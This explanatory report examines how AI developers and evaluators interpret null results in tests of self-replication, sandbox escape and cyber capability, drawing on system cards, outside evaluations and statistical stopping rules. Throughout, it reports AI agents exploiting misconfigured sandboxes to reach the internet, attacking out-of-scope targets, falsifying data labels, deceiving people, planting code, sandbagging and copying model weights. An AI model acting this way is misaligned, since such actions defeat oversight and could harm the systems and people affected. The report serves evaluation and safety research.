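*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, notes that the most severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model. A developer can't assume that the released version would behave the same way, or that later training removed the ability along with the behaviour. The released version needs its own test, and an earlier version's success gives evaluators good reason to search longer before they accept a null result.

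### Faulty environments or dangerous models

Many of these incidents would not have happened in a well-built test. In its first report, Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes all four cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than independent model failures.

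Good evidence supports this view. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model tried to quit seven more times during the run. Anthropic also replayed the internal research model's run, this time offering a working way to give up without penalty. In replays from the point where its target had disappeared, the model took that option every time. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark.

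But Anthropic no longer considers the configuration error a sufficient explanation. When it showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time, the model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, it had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but didn't significantly change what it did. The model abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

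AISI's results also count against the idea that the environment alone explains this behavior. Errors in the prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents acted outside their limits even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag test, models in the same kind of flawed exercise acted harmfully at rates from 12% to 82%, so how often an agent takes an opportunity created by a flawed environment depends partly on the model.

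The environmental explanation is more convincing as a limit on claims about capability. Claude reached the internet through connections that were already open, and the first three incidents involved basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. These incidents don't show that the models could break out of a properly sealed environment. According to Anthropic's comparison of the cases, OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

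None of this shows that an agent could replicate itself. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents, and the most serious actions in AISI's report involved deceiving people and planting code. An agent that reaches an outside machine still has to install and start a working model there, and GPT-5 failed at that stage in every Palisade run.

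## What developers and evaluators publish about their effort

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes evaluations that ran inside the company's own sandbox software. Models had taken advantage of configuration errors there, but Anthropic found none that had broken through the boundary to reach outside systems. How much this shows about the models' ability to escape depends on how many runs Anthropic checked and how many gave the model a reason to leave. Anthropic is also telling pre-release models to try to escape from its virtual machines, so that it can find and fix weaknesses. Failures in those runs would be stronger evidence that the models can't escape, because they are supposed to be trying.

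Kaur checked whether developers publish the figures needed to weigh such results. She reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025. A developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and attempts in only one case. None of the documents gave the correlation between attempts. Kaur calls the review preliminary and is preparing a fuller audit.

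### Counts in the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is an improvement by Kaur's first criterion because it gives exact counts for several results. The table covers four tests from the card. In Sandbox Bench, the model attacks software similar to what OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and control network traffic. In the browser test, it looks for unknown flaws in a widely used browser. AISI's test measures whether the model attacks open-source projects outside its assigned scope, and Apollo's measures whether it falsifies data in a simulated research task. "Not stated" means OpenAI's written description of the test doesn't give the information.

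| | Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Browser attack (OpenAI) | Out-of-scope attacks (AISI) | False data labels (Apollo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or prompts | 22 targets | One browser, one initial prompt | Two wordings of the scope; number of scenarios not stated | One task; number of wordings not stated |
| Runs | Not stated | Not stated | 499 and 500 | 10,000 baseline, 20,000 control |
| Token or time limit per run | Not stated | Not stated; success after 29 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
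| Tools | Source code, isolated test environment | Source code, debuggers, web access, up to 64 helper agents | Simulated by other models | Not stated |
| Model without refusals | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable, tests propensity | Not applicable, tests propensity |
| Staff time | Not stated | Experts supervised; hours not stated | Not stated | Three days for all of Apollo's tests |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 | Not stated | Scope without an explicit ban: 60 of 499 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36 of 100 |
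| Result for Astra | 10 of 22 | Success | 2 of 500 with an explicit ban | 17 of 10,000 baseline, 0 of 20,000 control |
| Confidence bound | Not stated | Not applicable | Not stated | Not stated |

Sandbox Bench is the closest of these to a test of escape. Astra succeeded against four of five programs that run code, five of 14 that read files and one of three that control outgoing traffic. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell how secure the other 12 targets are. One failed attempt at a target is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, and five failed attempts are compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

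OpenAI does give this information for other tests. It made five attempts at each of 41 flaws on ExploitBench, and four at each of 262 programs on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can analyse software without its source code. For ExploitGym, it reports the success rate at different numbers of output tokens, so readers can check whether Astra's success rate was still rising near the limit.

The outside evaluators' counts show how much a result can depend on a test's size and wording. Astra falsified labels in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 baseline runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. Apollo saw none in the 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. That gives an upper bound of about one in 6,700 on the falsification rate with that prompt, but only for this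 simulated task.

In AISI's test, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 0.4% when they more explicitly ruled it out. Both rates are lower than the 29.2% that The Next Web later reported from AISI's simulations, perhaps because the scenarios or settings differed. Readers can't interpret a rate unless the evaluator also publishes the relevant wording of the instructions.

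The largest null result in the card comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model graded each replay from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the rate of level 4 behaviour would be about one in 18,000 tasks.

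Each replay covered only the final turn of a task, which weakens that bound because a plan that needed several turns might not have appeared. The bound also depends on how reliably the monitor recognises such a plan. OpenAI checked the monitor on artificial examples, which are the only cases, apart from false alarms, that it has scored 4. If OpenAI published the share of those examples that the monitor caught, readers could adjust the bound.

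OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some results, including those from its jailbreak and sandbagging tests. For the sandbagging tests, it took three samples per question and used Wilson intervals. If it counted the three samples as independent trials, those intervals are probably too narrow.

### When a zero has a comparison

OpenAI also tested whether Astra, when given very hard ExploitGym problems, would attack a decoy, a vulnerable service that was not its assigned target. Astra never did, but GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of cases at its maximum reasoning setting. Sol therefore served as a positive control, although OpenAI doesn't use that term. Its attacks showed that the test can elicit this behaviour, which makes Astra's negative result more informative.

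Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to caution that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It added that the decoy test used only two planted services, so the result is limited evidence about other tasks. Readers still need the number of runs to calculate a bound on the failure rate, even for those two services.

Another zero in the card is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra sets of five candidate proteins and asked it to identify which would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, while the previous model, Sol, scored 7.6%. A version of Astra without refusals also scored 0.0%, so refusals are unlikely to have caused the zero. The drop may be due to the test set-up, the way Astra answers, or a real loss of ability.

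OpenAI has retired the protein test. It found that some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable name that each set contained exactly one correct protein. That hint should have made the task easier, so it doesn't explain why the final model scored zero.

Reports also need to count refusals separately, because evaluators score them differently. OpenAI counts them as correct answers on several biology tests, whereas SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions. On OpenAI's run of a virology test, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with them counted as right. Excluding them would give about 60%.

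The choice of how to count refusals matters much more for a null result. GPT-5.1 refused 42 of its 127 runs in the Palisade experiments and failed the rest. OpenAI's method would count the refusals as successes and give a score of 33%, while SecureBio's would exclude them and give zero successes in 85 runs. Readers can make either calculation if the developer publishes the number of refusals.

### What the frameworks require

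The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Each company sets out in its own framework which capabilities can trigger stricter safeguards.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated Astra in three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Replication is not one of them, which fits the statement by Air and colleagues that OpenAI no longer holds up releases over it. But the cybersecurity category covers some of the same skills. A model reaches the Critical level in that category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model would have little trouble with the first half of a replication attempt, and OpenAI requires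 strong safeguards for it whether or not it can also copy a model.

Air and colleagues also report that Anthropic dropped replication from a set of capability thresholds. Anthropic still analyses the risk in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Each has a section of about two pages on "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", which is one of eight numbered pathways to harm in the first report and one of six in the second. A developer can rate this risk as low because the model is unlikely to try or because safeguards would stop it, so a low rating does not necessarily mean that tests found no capability.

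An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined early signs of self-replication ability as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. Under that definition, a model that scored 40% because of a faulty scaffold would lack the ability, and better elicitation would seem to create it. A threshold that describes the ability and treats the tasks as evidence of it allows for the possibility that evaluators missed something.

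Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company traces the main ways a model could cause such harm and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities needed. A model that clearly lacks one of those capabilities can't cause the harm in that way. This could save a lot of testing, but as with the milestone method, the model may find a way to cause harm that the company didn't foresee.

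The Gemini report's domains include cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment, but none is named for replication. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments combine early-warning tests with a wider analysis of capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

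Developers also argue from comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The argument is reasonable, but it relies partly on the earlier model's tests, so readers also need to know how thorough those tests were.

A comparison of overall capability can also miss an advantage on one skill. Anthropic reports in a later card that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Replication depends on a few specific steps, and a model that is weaker overall could be better at the step that stopped its predecessor.

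Sometimes developers can no longer get a negative result. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with less confidence, and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic refers to increased uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

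### From a test result to a release decision

Even a detailed card may not show how a result affected the decision to release a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, examines whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. It argues that when a step is missing, readers get only a summary of the company's judgement and "partial traceability" to the decision. A null result needs the same step-by-step explanation, because an upper bound of 5% might be reassuring for one use of a model and alarming for another.

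Outside reviewers who compare company disclosures can give credit for describing a test without checking how thorough it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, lists the elicitation set-up (such as the ability to run Bash and Python commands) and baseline scores among the methods disclosed for one set of cyber tests. Both are useful, but a company could publish them without giving the number of runs.

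Some companies have published less. In 2025, Fortune reported criticism of the short model cards for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. An AI governance expert objected that this might leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model. A negative result for the original would then not cover a version Google had trained further for coding or cybersecurity.

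Kaur proposes that developers commit in advance to the capabilities they will test, the success rates they need to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule. This would prevent a developer from running 50 attempts, seeing no successes and then choosing a standard that 50 attempts can meet. She also wants independent evaluators to assess whether a test's design supports the developer's claim, since better statistics can't remove a company's interest in the outcome.

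### The case against full disclosure

Publishing every prompt and transcript could help attackers, because the transcript of a successful replication contains a working method for breaking into a machine and installing a model there. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products that Astra broke into, along with the details of the attacks, because some systems may still have the flaws it exploited. OpenAI also keeps its detailed biological scenarios private but shares them with selected outside experts.

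Full disclosure can also spoil a test, because the published details may end up in a later model's training data. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different, published one. OpenAI believes such prior knowledge may have inflated Astra's score of 100%, so it built a private version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. For tests of escape, publishing a decoy's design might also train later models to recognise and avoid decoys.

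These are good reasons to withhold prompts, transcripts and descriptions of targets, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of runs. OpenAI's account of Sandbox Bench gives the number of targets of each type and Astra's successes against them without naming any of the software. Adding the number of attempts Astra had at each target would not help an attacker or let a later model memorise an answer.

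Publishing a test's budget is slightly more sensitive when the attack succeeds, because it gives attackers some idea of what such an attack requires. OpenAI evidently considered that risk acceptable when it reported that Astra needed 29 hours and up to 64 helper agents to attack a browser. An attacker who sees the budget of a failed test learns only that this much effort was not enough. If an exact figure were too revealing, a developer could publish a range, such as 10 million to 100 million tokens per run.

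Test sets can also stay private without the developer being the only one who can judge them. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold the prompts and control who sees them. Those bodies could then check a developer's reported counts against the original records, which readers of a public summary can't do.

### A null result reported in full

Kaur offers a 22-item template for reporting a null result. It includes the number of independent trials, the number of successes, the number of runs per prompt, how correlated those runs are, and how often the procedure finds the behaviour in unsafe models and in acceptable ones. Developers who use the template also have to state how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, because that determines how much evidence they need.

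Kaur argues that developers already have the necessary data. They clearly have the counts, but they may not have items such as the success rate on a positive control, which requires new runs if the developer has never tried the full procedure on one.

She designed the template for harmful outputs in general, and a replication test also needs separate entries for tools, token limits, refusals and the furthest milestone reached. The table below adapts the template to GPT-5's null result in the Palisade experiments, assuming that the runs were divided as evenly as possible among the seven prompts.

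| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability tested | Installing a working replica on a machine the agent has broken into |
| Procedure | Direct orders to replicate, in seven wordings; target with a simple flaw |
| Trial unit | One run |
| Runs | 50, of which GPT-5 refused 3, leaving 47 |
| Successes | 0 |
| Runs per prompt | Six or seven |
| Correlation between runs on one prompt | Unknown; 0.3 assumed |
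| Upper bound if runs are independent | 6.2% |
| Upper bound allowing for correlation | 12% |
| Positive control | GPT-5.4: 12 replicas in 36 runs it did not refuse, an interval of 20% to 50% |
| Furthest milestone | Copied the weights in 20 runs; never started the server |

The 12% comes from the beta-binomial method. The assumed correlation also weakens the comparison with GPT-5.4. The chance that a model as capable as GPT-5.4 would fail all 47 runs is less than one in a hundred million if the runs are independent, but about one in 12,000 with the assumed correlation. Using the lower end of GPT-5.4's interval, 20%, raises it further, to about one in 200. All three calculations support the conclusion that GPT-5 was worse at this task, but the evidence is far weaker than the first figure suggests.

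A complete entry would add the token and time limits, the number of runs that reached them, and any check for sandbagging. A developer could then state the result in one sentence: "In 47 runs across seven prompts, GPT-5 produced no working replica, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 12% under these conditions if runs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3."

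## How evaluators decide to stop searching

That entry gives the number of runs GPT-5 had, but not the reason Air and colleagues stopped at 50. Evaluators have used or proposed at least six rules for ending a search, and a null result means something different under each. METR's 2024 example protocol combines several.

### A fixed budget

Evaluators can stop when they have used up their planned time, money or runs. METR designed its protocol for a small team with less than $2 million and about a month, which it considered a reasonable delay for a release or a larger training run. Ten tests a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR thought spending much more than that would start to strain the smallest leading developers. On each task, the agent's computing budget should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the work.

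The limits evaluators set on their search depend on what a developer can afford, which has little to do with how hard the capability is to find. They also become outdated quickly. METR wrote that agents generally didn't make good use of much larger budgets, but AISI later found that newer models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Evaluators may have to stop searching before they are satisfied because their access to the model ends. METR had about ten days to work on o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, and could not confidently set an upper bound on its abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

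A budget has one statistical advantage, which is that evaluators who fix the number of runs in advance can't stop when the results happen to look good. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget. The guide doesn't specify which work a team short of money should do first.

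### A sample size based on tolerated risk

Evaluators can instead work out how many runs they need from how much risk they will accept. Kaur starts from the *loss ratio* L, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice on average when

P(unsafe) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(safe) × cost of a delay,

which means that the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. A null result multiplies the prior odds, O₀, by the likelihood ratio. The test therefore has to bring that ratio down to

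τ = 1/(L × O₀).

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay and the evaluators start from even odds, τ is 0.01. The table gives the number of independent failed runs needed to reach it. Kaur's figures assume that an acceptable model succeeds half as often as an unsafe one. For self-replication, an acceptable model may never succeed, in which case half as many runs are needed.

| Success rate of an unsafe model | Runs if an acceptable model succeeds half as often | Runs if an acceptable model never succeeds |
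|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 915 | 459 |
| One in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| One in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

Better procedures need far fewer trials. At the 90% and 10% rates of Kaur's example campaign, three clean campaigns are enough.

This rule's weakness is that someone has to choose its inputs. Evaluators who start from a 10% chance that the model is unsafe need 478 runs instead of 915, and those who start from 90% need 1,351. They also have to choose the success rate in the left-hand column, which changes the number of runs far more. Developers would therefore need to fix these inputs in advance, along with the rest of the test plan. Kaur's rule is only a proposal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a related calculation, power analysis, for choosing the number of test questions, but its guide covers automated question tests and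 leaves tests of agents to other documents.

In METR's protocol, the sample size depends on the results. Evaluators run every task once and calculate a 95% interval for the model's overall score. If the interval includes the danger threshold, they either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval lies below it. They also have to correct for the option of stopping early. METR saw little point in raising the confidence from 95% to 99%, because evaluators are usually much less sure that the threshold is in the right place.

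This protocol averages scores across runs, so a model that succeeds in 10% of its runs on a task gets a tenth of the credit. METR uses an average because its tasks are mostly routine steps, and an agent that completes each step 10% of the time is very unlikely to complete dozens in a row. But this reasoning applies only if a failure ends the attempt. An agent that keeps its progress needs about ten tries per step, so it could complete 24 such steps in about 240 tries.

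### A plateau in new findings

Evaluators can also continue until further attempts stop turning up anything new. Ecologists surveying a forest face the same decision when they ask how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they haven't seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this probability in 1953, building on an idea attributed to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals observed.

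Suppose evaluators sort 400 runs by the strategy the agent used, and six strategies appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run shows a new strategy is 6/400, or 1.5%. Six of the runs used a strategy that no other run did, so if all 400 were shuffled, the last would have a 6/400 chance of showing a strategy not seen in the first 399.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to expose flaws, and Böhme observed that people decided when to stop one mostly by experience and guesswork. Google's fuzzing service was then giving each of more than 50 projects roughly the same amount of time, although some searches stopped making progress within hours and others kept finding things for days. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the method's estimates became more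 accurate as the search went on, even though the fuzzer based new inputs on earlier ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the method to estimate how much of a system's actual use falls in conditions that its test data barely cover.

Such an estimate can have a wide margin of error. If six strategies each appear only once in 400 runs, the estimate is 1.5%, but a standard upper bound at 95% confidence is about 27%. A stopping rule based on the estimate alone may end a search too early when the sample is small, according to *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), a paper on sorting data into groups.

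The estimate is useless for a null result. If no run has succeeded, no kind of success has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0/n, which is zero whether evaluators have done one run or 10,000. Evaluators can count strategies instead of successes, as in the example above, but this estimates how likely the next run is to try something new, not how likely it is to succeed. Strategies may also plateau because of the prompts. If every prompt points the agent to the same flaw, the agent will probably repeat a few approaches, and new strategies will stop appearing almost immediately.

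Stopping at the first plateau also biases the result. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of finding something new. If evaluators decide in advance to make 59 attempts, they will find nothing new only about 5% of the time, so when that happens they can report with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5%. But if they make up to 400 attempts and stop as soon as 59 in a row find nothing new, they will wrongly reach that conclusion about 64% of the time.

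Checking results frequently does not make a null result less reliable when every run has failed. The error comes from restarting the count after a finding, as evaluators would if they dismissed a successful replication as a fluke and counted only the failures that followed.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a stopping rule that remains valid however often evaluators check the results. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold, such as 10%. Suppose a bettor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes half of it each time. The capital grows by 5% after a session with nothing new and shrinks by 45% after a session with a new failure. Testing can stop when the capital reaches 20. If the true chance is 10% or more, the bets at best break even on average,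 so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level. With these stakes, 62 sessions in a row with nothing new would be enough, and each new failure would require about 12 more. The actual procedure averages over many stakes and starting points.

Li and colleagues tested the stopping rule on records of real coding-agent sessions, which they sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The rule needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure was below 10%, even though the true chance was only about 15% at the start. They also prove that no valid rule can always stop quickly when the chance is just under the threshold.

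Three thousand agent runs is a lot of testing for a limit of 10%, and a rare success at replication could easily be among the kinds of failure still unseen. The rule also weights trivial and catastrophic failures equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Fixing failures until only real ones remain

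METR's elicitation guidelines base the decision to stop searching on why runs fail. Evaluators test the agent on practice tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause. Failures are spurious if a small fix would remove them on almost any task, as with refusals and software bugs. They are real if there is no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical point. A third group, called trade-offs, contains failures that evaluators could fix for one task but might make the agent worse at others by fixing. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but training it to hurry may cause more mistakes on other tasks.

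Evaluators can stop working on the practice tasks once they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the major causes of the remaining failures. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough. They then run the model on separate test tasks, fix any spurious failures there and leave the others uncorrected. The five-cause limit keeps the work manageable, but it lets evaluators stop while they are still finding new problems, when a plateau rule would require them to continue.

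METR considers a failure more likely to be spurious if an attentive person without special expertise can spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates a task's difficulty has a bad habit that training can probably remove, whereas one that errs in both directions is bad at judging difficulty. By these criteria, GPT-5's failures to start the server in the Palisade experiments could be spurious or real. A failure was spurious if a time limit cut the agent off, but probably real if the agent couldn't work out the right settings for the machine.

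That leaves a lot to the evaluators' judgement, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a fixable failure a real limit of the model. METR therefore wants a written explanation of each failed test run, which an outside reviewer can compare with the transcript. The evaluators also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later test that declaration by trying to find one. METR's *autonomy evals guide* lists the labour of finding and correcting failures as one drawback of this approach.

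Reading failed runs also can't reveal general improvements, such as a technique that makes the model reason better at everything, because no particular failure points to them. METR regards a month of work without large gains as moderately good evidence that nobody else will get them without a major effort, but adds that general progress with agents could later make such gains easy.

AISI's researchers follow a checklist for the same kind of work. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They record both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI's summary of the checklist doesn't define when a team has exhausted the techniques, and describes the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms.

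The International Network's guide follows AISI's advice to divide the test questions into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the total, and keep 20% to 30% for the final test. This prevents them from reporting a score on the same questions they used to tune the set-up.

Evaluators need to separate tuning from final testing mainly when they find no dangerous capability. A successful replication during tuning still shows that the model can replicate, but failures during tuning are weaker evidence because the evaluators hadn't finished improving the set-up. If they tune on 15 prompts and keep five for the final test, with 15 runs on each prompt, only 75 of the 300 runs use the finished set-up on new prompts. If every run fails and the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3.9% from those 75 runs,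 compared with 1.0% from all 300.

### Matching the effort of likely attackers

How hard evaluators need to search depends on who else will be trying. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a *bounding adversary* stands in during testing for the people or the model that the developer doesn't trust. If the stand-in is at least as dangerous as the original and fails, the original should fail too.

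For human attackers, evaluators compare the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and is more skilled. Both sides can read the same published research, so the red team should keep up as methods improve. AISI makes a similar comparison when it models malicious actors by their technical ability, subject knowledge and computing budget.

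The argument fails if the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can then work on the model indefinitely, including with tools that nobody has built yet. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". If the weights stay on secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as tools improve and respond if the model becomes dangerous, so the red team only has to match what attackers can do until the next test.

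When agents do most of the work, counting people may also understate how much effort users can put in after release. Even a highly skilled team that makes 300 runs has not matched the effort of a user who can afford 10,000.

The model can also be the untrusted party, because it may behave differently in use than in the test. Redwood suggests using, as the stand-in, a version of the model that developers have trained to show its full ability. That training may fail on a model that sandbags selectively, as Oak did in the auditing game. Randomly dividing the dangerous tasks between training and testing doesn't prevent this. In Redwood's example, the model holds back only on colluding with other models, and that task happens to fall in the test half.

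### Safety margins and retesting

Evaluators who can't be sure they have found a model's full ability can set the test threshold below the level that worries them. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude 3 in 2024. Its "red lines" marked abilities it wanted to detect while a model was still well short of dangerous, with a buffer of six times the effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing). Its "yellow line" tests were easier still, so Anthropic could assume that a model that failed them fell short of the red lines. If a model passed one, Anthropic would have to pause until it had safeguards in place or a harder test that could rule out the danger.

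Anthropic's teams also informally estimated how much their search might have missed. They gave a 30% chance that three more months of elicitation, with no further training of the underlying model, would take Claude 3 past the yellow line for autonomous replication, and a 5% chance that it would do so for cyberattacks.

Critics could reasonably ask whether a 30% chance of passing a warning test should count as passing it, since thieves who stole the model would have those three months. The argument against counting it is that the warning test already includes a margin, and that forecasters would find it harder to be honest if a high estimate could stop a project. The 30% was also less precise than it looked, because one contributor had allowed for changes in the yellow lines before the next round of tests, while others may have had the existing ones in mind.

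METR instead adds the margin to the score, raising the measured result to allow for later improvements in training and elicitation before comparing it with the threshold. METR also proposed a very cautious lower limit. If a model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, METR judged that the chance of a catastrophe was unlikely to exceed 0.1%, even after the developer scaled the model up fourfold. Current models passed that limit long ago, as their success on AISI's 12-hour hacking tasks shows.

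Google DeepMind still uses early-warning tests in its risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic give replication a smaller formal role than they did in 2024, so a margin for it now matters less at both companies.

A warning test has to detect an early enough step in the task. In the Palisade experiments, an alarm for starting the copied model's server would have sounded in only one of GPT-5.1's 85 usable runs, whereas an alarm for copying the weights would have sounded in 22. Retesting is also limited, because a developer that finds a new danger can restrict access to a model on its own servers but can't recall weights it has published.

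### The six rules applied to one null result

Suppose evaluators test a new model on a four-step replication task: breaking into a machine, taking full control of it, copying the weights across and starting the copy. They run each of 20 prompts 15 times, and all 300 runs fail. They have also run the same 300-run campaign ten times on a positive control and found the capability eight times.

The other details are invented too. In sixty runs, the agent took full control of the machine but did not copy the weights. Ninety runs reached the time limit while the agent was still making progress. Two evaluators worked on the test for a month, and the most capable group likely to misuse the model could assign five people for three months.

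| Rule | What the evaluators find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | They planned 300 runs and have made 300 | Stop |
| Tolerated risk, with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds | The likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the target is 0.01 | Run at least two more campaigns |
| Plateau in new findings | The estimate for successes is 0/300 | The rule gives no answer |
| Reading failed runs | Ninety runs ended too soon | Raise the time limit and repeat them |
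| Matching attackers' effort | They spent two person-months, against a possible 15 | Continue, or restrict access to the model |
| Safety margin and retesting | No run passed the third step, where they set the alarm | Stop for now and fix a date for the next test |

The likelihood ratio of 0.2 assumes that the campaign finds the capability in 80% of capable models and never in an incapable one. It lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 17%. Three independent campaigns without a success would bring the ratio to 0.008, just under the target. But eight detections in ten are compatible with a true detection rate of 49%. At that rate, the evaluators would need seven campaigns without a success in total.

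The same evidence looks different if we count runs instead of campaigns. If the 300 runs are independent, they meet the target only for models that would succeed in at least 1.5% of runs. If runs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, this minimum success rate rises to 4.4%. The control's success rate is probably below both of these rates, since independent runs with a success rate of about 0.5% would produce eight detections in ten campaigns.

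The time limit also affects the other calculations. Excluding the 90 runs that ended too soon raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1.0% to 1.4%, even if the remaining runs are independent. The new model can also use a higher limit in ways the control could not, so the evaluators should repeat the control campaigns with the new limit before relying on the 80% figure.

The safety margin is less certain than the table suggests, because only the 60 runs that took full control tested the third step, and the success rate there could still be as high as 4.9%. If the evaluators saved the state of those 60 machines, they could start several hundred more attempts from that point before choosing a date for the next test.
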